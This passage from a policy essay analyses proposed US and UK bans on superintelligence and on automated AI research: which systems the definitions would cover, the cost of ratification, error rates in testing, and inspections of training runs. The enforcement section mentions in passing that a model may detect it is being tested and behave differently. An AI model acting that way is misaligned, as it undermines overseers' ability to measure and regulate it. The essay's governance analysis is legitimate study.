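In the table, "caught" means a rule would apply to the system, whether the result is a ban, a pause or a duty to take precautions.

| Rule | Small coding model | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US superintelligence ban, early summary | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| US superintelligence ban, later release | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |
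| US precursor characteristics, as Roll Call lists them | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| US pause, 10^25 operations, as Landes reports it | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| UK superintelligence ban | Not caught | Not caught | Unclear | Not caught |
| UK ban on automated AI research | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |
| UK precautions on precursor skills | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Unclear |
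| Anthropic, 2025: automate an entry-level researcher | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |
| OpenAI, 2025: "High" | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: automate any AI team | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

Anthropic's lawyers would contest the two "caught" cells in the first row, perhaps by arguing that "a broad range" means nearly everything a person can do. But the early summary requires only a match, and a court might well decide that coding, translation, research summaries and legal drafting are already a broad range.

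The American list of precursor characteristics is the only rule that leaves all four systems in doubt. The small coding model is in doubt because it might be able to produce a false statement or edit its own settings file. AlphaFold is in doubt because knowing a protein's shape could help somebody design a biological weapon, and "uplift" sets no minimum amount of help. The bill's exact wording may resolve some of these doubts. Tegmark and other supporters of a ban want to keep AlphaFold, so they too have reason to ask for a minimum.

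The British definition of superintelligence is the only rule that might cover Mythos 5.1 but not Fable 5.1. It applies to a system, which can reasonably include the filters around a model, and Fable's filters send dangerous cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 probably has much less hacking ability than it would need to subvert the police or the intelligence services, but nobody has specified how much would count, so it is unclear whether the definition covers it.

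Whether the British ban on automated research applies depends on what Anthropic does. An accountant who uses Fable 5.1 for spreadsheets is not pursuing automated AI research, and neither is Anthropic when it sells her access. But if Anthropic developed the same model partly to run research without approval at each stage, building it could be an offence. The ban could therefore punish Anthropic without settling whether customers may keep using the model.

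The British precautions may or may not cover the small coding model and AlphaFold, because gains in one ability can transfer to another. Practice at completing code may help a model attack software, and knowledge of proteins may help with biological weapons. The proportionality requirement suggests that ministers would ask little or nothing of either developer, but the draft leaves that to regulations that have not been written.

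The evidence leaves some doubt about whether current models meet the companies' thresholds. An entry-level researcher is usually given a problem to work on, and Kirgis and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering once it was given one. It also gave up on ideas too early, which a supervisor would correct in a new employee. OpenAI's "High" level requires only a very good engineering assistant, so today's strongest models may well reach it. None of the four systems would meet Google DeepMind's threshold for automating a whole team, because people still choose the research directions.

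The compute line and the early American definition would therefore catch the general models, while the stricter research thresholds would not. This supports the critics' prediction about the rules now before Congress. It doesn't support the stronger claim that no workable definition exists, because the British draft separates supervised from autonomous research without banning any model by name or score. That distinction may, however, be too easy to satisfy.

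### Defining a ban by outcome or by number

Lawyers can define dangerous AI by what it could do to the world or by features that an official can measure, such as training compute. British traffic law uses both approaches. It sets speed limits, which police can enforce with cameras. It also bans dangerous driving, defined as driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, which covers people who drive dangerously below the speed limit.

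Supporters of outcome definitions fear loss of control, and no amount of computing is dangerous by itself. A definition based on outcomes doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, and a company can't avoid it by staying just under a compute threshold. It also doesn't cover a large translation model that poses no threat. Sobel has argued that superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. If he is right, it would be strange for a law to permit such a system because efficient training kept it under a compute threshold.

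However, the same campaign's definitions show how hard it is to describe an outcome consistently. The amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the three conditions are joined by "and", a system that could defeat the British government without disturbing other countries might not count under the amendment, though the bill's definition would cover it.

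A more basic objection is that prosecutors would have to prove that a system has an ability it has never used, and experts would disagree about it. A court can judge dangerous driving from what the driver did, but a ban on superintelligence would have to apply before a system did something like subvert the army. Tests of models can also give wrong results. In the United States, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike down one that is too vague. Landes says the American bill needs a definition of superintelligence that survives constitutional scrutiny.

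Developers can check before training whether a numerical threshold clearly covers their model, but the threshold can miss capable models, cover harmless ones and go out of date. Legislators can let officials update it, but those officials then need some idea of the outcome they are trying to prevent, and they face the same argument about definitions that the legislators did.

Drafters have tried to combine the two approaches. MIRI's treaty does this with a presumption about anyone who exceeds the compute limits, and ControlAI uses the four precursor skills similarly. For example, if a developer's work produces a material improvement in hacking, the court must presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would call it meaningful. Official test thresholds would be evidence of this, but not conclusive.

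Even when the presumption applies, prosecutors would still have to show, to convict a developer, that it failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable expert would have stopped. But new frontier models tend to be better at hacking than earlier ones, partly because they are better at coding, so the presumption would apply to most of their developers. The British bill could therefore discourage companies from building the next general model, even though its definition of superintelligence probably covers no existing model.

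## What the breadth of a ban means for ratification

Rules with low thresholds would cover the general models that businesses already pay for. According to step 5 of the argument, states will therefore be reluctant to ratify such rules, or formally accept them as binding. A government that gives up a weapon has to answer to far more voters if it also gives up software its banks and hospitals rely on. Past arms treaties offer some evidence about how much this matters, because every modern one has limited technology with some civilian use.

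### Which technologies states have managed to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why states have limited some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. It focuses on information. Before a state trusts a treaty, it wants to see enough of its rival's activities to catch cheating, but the rival doesn't want to expose other secrets.

Two features of a technology affect this trade-off. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a nuclear fuel plant reveals little about a country's tanks or car factories, but inspecting its satellites may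 reveal a great deal about its other forces.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a treaty: ballistic missiles since about 1970 | Treaties with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Treaties with intrusive inspections: production of nuclear fuel | A "dead zone" with almost no treaties: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

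Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some more than once because they had changed over time. Five fell in the dead zone. States concluded only one treaty on any of these five, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Rockets show how much the first feature can matter. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. American officials could tell them apart from a distance, and they stopped demanding inspections and agreed to limits on missiles. Relations between the two countries had also improved, so the change in the rockets doesn't fully explain the agreement.

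### Where research-capable models fit

The theory is about military and civilian uses, but its questions also apply to dangerous and ordinary uses of AI. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's uses are by its physical properties, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The dangerous and ordinary uses of a research-capable model are hard to distinguish by most of these criteria. The model is a file of numbers like any other, developers train it in much the same way, and a company can switch it from writing payroll software to writing training code by changing its instructions. Deployment gives the clearest sign, because someone who can see what the chips are doing can tell a training experiment from a customer's question.

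The models are also easy to copy and widely used, which puts them in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in general there too. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, which for AI research would mean a use restriction. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after a violation. This is a bigger drawback for self-improvement than for most weapons, because a single violation might produce a much stronger model.

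However, the verdict on AI is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enhance weapons, such as electricity, and AI is more like those. States have never limited such technologies by treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe say there was little to gain from doing so. If AI research could cause a catastrophe, states would have much more to gain from limiting it.

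A broad ban may also avoid part of the dead zone, because a limit on training compute applies regardless of what a model can do. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation with visible power and cooling. The same cluster may serve commercial, intelligence and military work, so inspections would still be sensitive. But a compute limit puts AI closer to warships and aircraft in the table, and states have often reached agreements on those. The drawback is that the treaty also stops useful models.

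### An illustrative rule for joining

A simple rule can show how a state might weigh this cost. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. A state joins a ban if:

*B*(1 − *p*) > *φV* + *pL*

*B* is the safety the state gains if its rival complies, and *p* is the chance that the rival cheats. *V* is the value of all useful models, *φ* is the share of them that the ban catches, and *L* is the loss from being cheated. The left side is the safety the state can expect, and the right side is the value it gives up for certain plus the loss it can expect from the rival's cheating.

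Suppose *B* = 100, *V* = 200, *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 100. If the ban covers a fifth of useful models, the state would gain 90 and lose 40 + 10 = 50, so it joins. If the ban covers four-fifths, the loss would be 160 + 10 = 170, so the state declines. It is indifferent at 40%. The table shows how changing one number moves this limit.

| Change from the example | Share of models at which the state is indifferent |
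|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Safety is worth twice as much (*B* = 200) | 85% |
| Models are worth twice as much (*V* = 400) | 20% |
| The rival is more likely to cheat (*p* = 0.3) | 20% |
| Being cheated costs three times as much (*L* = 300) | 30% |

As critics say, governments are less likely to join a broader ban, all else being equal. But a government that doubled its estimate of the danger would accept a ban about twice as broad.

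The share *φ* must be measured by value, not by number of models. A ban on the 20 strongest models would cover a tiny fraction of all models, but those 20 probably account for most customer spending. *φV* also depends on whether existing models stay in use. Under MIRI's draft treaty, customers would keep the models they have and lose only later improvements, so *φV* would start small and grow each year.

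### What the models are worth

The best recent revenue figures come from Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. The company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*), then reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). American rules require a company that lists its shares to publish audited annual accounts, so auditors should have checked the figures up to 2025. The 2026 figure covers only part of a year, and companies may publish part-year figures unaudited.

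More than 11,900 of the customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A ban that covered Claude would therefore affect large employers in many industries, and they could lobby against it.

Revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. This is about 0.2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the sales are abroad. Other AI companies would add to the total, and revenue leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Still, the country could manage without this income today, and the larger loss would be the models that don't exist yet.

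Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $2 trillion, or roughly 30 times its annual revenue at the latest rate. The shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. A price this high makes sense only if buyers expect sales to grow enormously, presumably because models will improve. A freeze that left every current product on sale could still wipe out much of the company's market value.

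Anthropic's suppliers are exposed too, because of how much the company has committed to spend on computing. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts the commitment at $518 billion, and Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts it at roughly $800 billion.

Even a narrow ban on research ability might be costly to shareholders. As Zvi reads Anthropic's IPO prospectus, the company makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that without it, Anthropic will lose to its rivals. In the same document, Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up research may cause models to advance faster than it can make them safe, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Both supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore quote the prospectus.

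### The United States after the November elections

In the United States the president negotiates and signs a treaty, but can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, though it includes measures against national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Since the administration won't require licences, it seems unlikely to send a ban to the Senate, although it has agreed to a dialogue with China about AI risks. Trump remains president until January 2029.

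Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman, said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, which might mean restrictions on countries that stay outside them. Such restrictions would make joining the agreements more attractive but would not narrow the ban.

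In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) is not sure that moderate Democrats will support the bill. Its breadth may be one reason for them to hesitate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's marks of superintelligence. Many models on sale already have some of that ability. The bill's pause would also stop companies from modifying the larger models they already sell, according to The Standard.

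Other members want more specific measures. Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban AI systems that design more capable ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring also sees some support in both parties for banning superintelligence, but the backers it names are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

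This pattern fits step 5, since the bill with named support from both parties restricts the least. It is weak evidence, because the parties also differ over regulation in general. Some measures related to AI can win the support of two-thirds of the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would not take away anyone's access to a model but would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

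Senators who dislike a treaty can also say that nobody can verify it. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check that the Soviet Union wasn't testing nuclear weapons underground, and the Soviets offered three. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. When the Senate voted on a full test ban in 1999, only 48 senators supported it. Opponents of an AI treaty could raise similar doubts about any test of research ability.

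A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by asking both houses to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Nixon did in 1972 with the first limits on missile launchers. A president can also make a political commitment that isn't legally binding. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that many such arrangements have succeeded, including some with no formal agreement. Both routes still depend on a president who wants limits.

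### China's reasons to join or refuse

China doesn't appear to have taken a public position on banning research-capable models. American writers disagree about what it would want. Khanna thinks its leaders fear losing control of AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says China knows it is behind on general models and the chips to run them, so it benefits if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

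The risk that China would overtake the United States is a reason to distrust a ban that China could evade, or one that the United States adopted alone. If both countries complied, China would have to stop as well. The country that is behind would give up less valuable models than the leader would, and the leader could no longer extend its lead. But the ban would also keep the country that is behind in second place, and it might refuse the ban if it expected to catch up. Vaynman and Volpe note that China seems unwilling to discuss nuclear limits until it matches the United States.

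The leading country may be harder to persuade. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason even to accept monitoring. In the illustrative rule, such an advantage would raise *V* for the leader, and it would lose the most under a broad ban.

### Why a broad ban might be easier to ratify

Breadth counts against joining in the rule, but it can also affect the other quantities. Suppose a narrow ban catches a fifth of useful models but is easy to evade, so the chance of cheating is 0.4. With the other numbers as before, the state compares 60 with 40 + 40 = 80, and declines. Suppose a broad ban catches four-fifths but is easier to check and prevents more dangers, so *p* is 0.1 and *B* is 200. The state compares 180 with 170, and joins. These numbers are no better founded than the earlier ones, but they show that a state could reasonably refuse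 the narrow ban and accept the broad one.

A broad ban also treats rivals alike. If it stops every training run above a certain size, neither side has to accept the other's account of what its models are for. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over such an account when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite in orbit. The Americans replied that it wasn't a weapon but struggled to suggest how the Soviets could check.

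A ban on every spacecraft that could approach a satellite would have settled the argument, but it would have included the Shuttle, which the Americans refused to give up. General AI models present the same choice between a narrow ban, which leaves each side guessing about the other's models, and a broad one, which requires both to give up something they value.

The United States and the Soviet Union did accept a broad rule in 1987, when they banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A range limit is simple to explain, as a compute limit would be. But the missiles had no civilian uses comparable to AI's in banking and medicine, so the treaty is a poor guide to what states would do about AI.

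Vaynman and Volpe have since suggested making the uses easier to distinguish. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware or carry technical markers. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. A similar arrangement for AI research would let states allow ordinary models while restricting marked ones, which would reduce *φ*. But each company would have to keep its own researchers from using an unmarked model, and it would have a strong commercial reason to let them use one.

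The AI incidents of 2026 might increase support for a broad ban by making the danger seem more real, but the evidence so far is mixed. Crowell & Moring expects Congress to respond to recent break-ins by AI agents by focusing on cybersecurity, with proposals to make companies liable for such attacks and to set standards for using agents, neither of which would ban any model.

Current polling doesn't settle the matter either. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two subjects and wasn't about a ban. Voters also passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centres, but Landes reports that they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would still support a ban if it also meant giving up better versions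 of the AI they use at work.

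## What the overlap means for enforcement

Under the 1987 missile treaty, an inspector who found one ground-launched missile with a banned range had found a violation. Violations of a capability ban would seldom be so clear. Suppose the law allows models to score up to 50 on a test of AI research. An inspector might have to distinguish between two models from the same company, one scoring 49 and the other 51, that were built in much the same way and can both write payroll software and training code. Inspectors would therefore have trouble telling which developers had complied, even if every developer wanted to. This difficulty is separate from the one in step 6 of the argument, which is that enforcement will be hard because many people will have a reason to evade the ban.

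### Errors near the line

Suppose inspectors test 100 models, 10 of which are banned, and the test is right 90% of the time for both banned and lawful models. Inspectors will flag 9 of the 10 banned models, but also 9 of the 90 lawful ones. Half of their accusations will be false, and one banned model will pass.

The test produces so many false accusations because lawful models outnumber banned ones. If 50 of the 100 models were over the line, the same test would produce 45 correct accusations and 5 false ones. A narrow ban on a rare ability is therefore harder to enforce by testing than a broad one. Nobody appears to have published error rates for tests of AI research ability, so the 90% figure is an assumption.

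A single error rate is also too simple, because a test makes most of its mistakes on models close to the limit. In the table, the limit is a score of 50, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| True scores of the 100 models | Correct accusations | False accusations | Banned models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 60, 90 at 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 at 52, 45 at 48, 45 at 40 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
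| 10 at 52, 90 at 48 | 7 | 31 | 3 |

Models would probably cluster near the line, because the most useful model a company could lawfully sell would be just below it and leading companies are often only a few months apart. Changing the threshold at which inspectors accuse a model doesn't help much. In the last row, they would have to accuse about 62 lawful models to catch 9 of the 10 banned ones, and they would miss nearly all the banned ones if they limited themselves to one false accusation.

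Repeating the test reduces random error. The average of 25 runs would have an error of 1 point, which would make the last row about as good as the first. The 25 runs would cost $75,000 plus the reviewers' time, at the $3,000 per run that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents. That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that recurs in every run. The testers may not know the best way to instruct the model, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Scher concludes that measured performance can justify further investigation but can't settle whether a developer broke the rules. Using tests to prompt investigations is reasonable, but a capability ban makes the model's ability itself the offence, so enforcing it requires establishing what the model can do.

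### Gains after the test

A correct test result can also go out of date. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can become more capable without any advance in the underlying model. People can use more computing power on each answer, build better software around the model, or give it restricted data or equipment that its testers didn't have. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which would have to comply with any such ban.

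A small model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers found a better way to use computing power when it generates answers. In software, Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once somebody publishes a design like this, others can easily copy it.

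Suppose a model passes the test with a score of 46. A year later, customers let it work much longer on each problem, which adds 3 points. A programmer then publishes software that lets several copies check one another's experiments, which adds 4. The model now scores 53, which fails the test, although nobody has changed its parameters. Under a capability ban, the developer and everyone else with a copy would hold a banned model because of the programmer's software.

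Drafters could leave a margin for later gains. If they expected a gain of 7 points, they could set the limit at 43 instead of 50, but the ban would then cover more ordinary models. They could also retest models regularly. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could ever do. But the answer would change as computing got cheaper. An American agency would normally need several months to several years to adjust the limit, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

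One objection is that the underlying model still determines most of what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known gains came from models at or near the frontier. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents used its whole budget and still wrote a poor paper, which suggests that extra computing doesn't supply research judgement. Barnett adds that if dangerous gains take a lot of computing, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

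Restricted data may be harder to deal with. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. For AI research, the equivalent might be a frontier company's records of its own experiments. An outside tester without those records could underestimate what the model can do inside the company.

### Models already in circulation

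If a government sets a limit after companies have released models that exceed it, the government has to decide what to do about those models. It could recall them, exempt every model trained before a certain date, or publish a fixed list of permitted models and ban the rest.

| Approach | What users keep | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Only models below the line | Products people rely on, with no proof that every copy has gone |
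| Exemption by date | Every model trained in time | Control over dangerous models that already exist |
| Frozen list | Only the models on the list | New models, including harmless ones |

A recall would work best for a model that runs only on its developer's own computers, because the developer could stop serving it. Proving that the developer had deleted it would be much harder. Barnett notes that training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and that even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. He calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, a recall would mostly affect those willing to obey it.

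Exempting models trained before a set date avoids this, and MIRI's draft treaty takes roughly this approach. But such an exemption gives developers a reason to train as much as they can before the deadline. Barnett expects states to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and companies could likewise stockpile models. A developer that finished a model just before the deadline could sell it for years, while a rival that finished an identical model just after could not. Better software could also keep improving the exempt models.

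With a frozen list, inspectors could compare a model's file with a registered copy instead of testing its abilities. American chemical law works a little like this, in that the Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies have made in the United States, and a company needs a licence to make anything else. But the agency adds new substances to its list. A frozen list would exclude new models for reading X-rays as well as new frontier models. It would also exclude versions of open-weight models that people have adapted for their own work, unless officials registered each one.

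Scher considers a related rule under which AI chips would run only approved models. Because nobody can show that a model is incapable of restricted research, Scher thinks a list of approved models makes more sense than a list of banned ones. The chips would have to prove which model they were running, though, and the nearest precedent, copy protection for music and films, has a poor record. The rule would also affect only chips that inspectors could monitor.

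When widely used products exceed a limit, governments may also respond by raising it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers based on how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Operations per second eventually became an obsolete measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A limit on AI research ability could face the same pressure each time a popular model passed it.

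### Choosing whom to accuse

If most leading developers arguably break a rule, officials can choose which of them to prosecute. Suppose inspectors flag 18 models and the government has the staff for two cases. It might choose the two most dangerous models, but it might also choose a company that criticised the president, or leave alone one that supplies the army. With penalties as severe as those in the Sanders–Casar bill, even the threat of a case would give officials a lot of power over a company.

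A government could limit favouritism in enforcement by publishing its tests, giving the decision to an independent body and requiring officials to give reasons whenever they drop a case. Favouritism would then be easier to spot, but if the evidence in borderline cases is weak, officials could still give a plausible reason for almost any choice.

States have no common prosecutor, so each would make its own accusations. The United States and the Soviet Union had a long dispute of this kind after signing a 1974 treaty to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Lawful and unlawful tests differed only in size. Detecting an explosion and identifying it as nuclear were easy, but estimating its size was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

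The Reagan administration said that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that such claims were wrong because American analysts had overestimated the size of the explosions by not allowing properly for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. *Test ban compliance* reported that remote measurements weren't accurate enough to verify compliance, and described an American alternative based on hydrodynamics instead of seismology.

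The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits joint verification experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. States could try something similar with AI by testing the same models together, using both countries' methods. Agreeing on the results would probably be harder than it was for explosions, because AI research ability has no agreed unit comparable to the kiloton. A Chinese model might also do worse with American testing software than with the software its developer built for it, much as the same explosion produces different signals in different rock.

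### Watching training runs instead

Supporters of a broad ban can reply that inspectors could avoid these disputes by looking for large training runs instead of measuring research ability. The inspectors then wouldn't need a copy of a rival state's model to test.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates how easily such runs could be detected. According to the paper, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

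They also cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for numerical caps, which they say prevent disputes over wording. But the states in that treaty agreed on a number and still argued for years about whether someone had exceeded it. Inspectors at a declared data centre could measure a training run more accurately than a distant seismograph could measure a nuclear test, because they could count the chips and check how long the chips ran. A developer might still dispute how hard the chips had worked, but this would matter only for runs near the limit. Secret runs would still have to be estimated from a distance.

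A broad ban also weakens step 6. More people would have a reason to evade it, but few would have the means, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and many employees, any of whom might report the project. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful ways to find secret projects. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee could also report a hidden data centre with more confidence than a suspicious test score. Step 6 is much stronger for a ban on possessing models, because anyone with a downloaded copy could break that ban by keeping the copy.

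In exchange, states would have to give up better models and let inspectors into their data centres, perhaps including military ones. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those treaties didn't require them to give up a technology that most of their large companies used.

### How long the easier detection would last

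The advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft assumes that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 100 in just over a year. These estimates come from years when researchers worked openly. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, so progress under a ban would probably be much slower.

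A lasting halt needs research restrictions, which bring back much of the overlap problem. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors couldn't reliably find groups of chips that small. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website proposes interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors in projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". An auditor would have to decide whether someone who makes a weather model train faster is also making language models cheaper to train.

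To avoid some of this, Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs in large, monitored data centres and look for unfamiliar methods relevant to frontier AI. People who developed a method in secret would eventually want such a data centre to use it at full scale. Inspectors would still have to judge relevance, but they would have specific code to examine. The check fails if a secret project has its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. That problem would become even harder once models could replace the researchers, because a secret project would then need only chips.

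### What American courts might allow

Research restrictions also face legal limits in the United States, even if inspectors can enforce them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that classifying AI research would probably lead to a classic prior restraint, a government order forbidding publication. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

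In 1971, the U.S. government failed to justify stopping newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. It succeeded in 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then printed similar information, and the case ended before a higher court could rule. In the bomb case, the government could point to the damage such weapons do. It would have more trouble justifying a ban on publishing a training method that is dangerous only if somebody later uses it to build a dangerous model.

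Even if a ban were valid, violations would be awkward to prosecute. Mark and Scher note that trials over leaked secrets can reveal more secrets, so officials often prefer administrative penalties. In a trial over a banned training method, prosecutors might have to explain the method to prove that the law covered it.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing requirement for releasing models to be easier to defend in court, provided the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, companies can appeal to a judge and the government has to justify a refusal. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which nobody uses to communicate. They warn that an outright ban on development would come closer to a classic prior restraint if courts decide that the First Amendment protects AI. A broader ban could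 therefore be harder to defend in court as well as harder to ratify.

A compute limit might avoid part of this problem, because it applies whatever a model writes, and courts are more lenient towards rules that don't depend on the content of speech. The training limit would then be easier to inspect and to defend in court than the research ban. If a court struck down only the research ban, American researchers could keep publishing better algorithms, which would weaken the training limit in every country.
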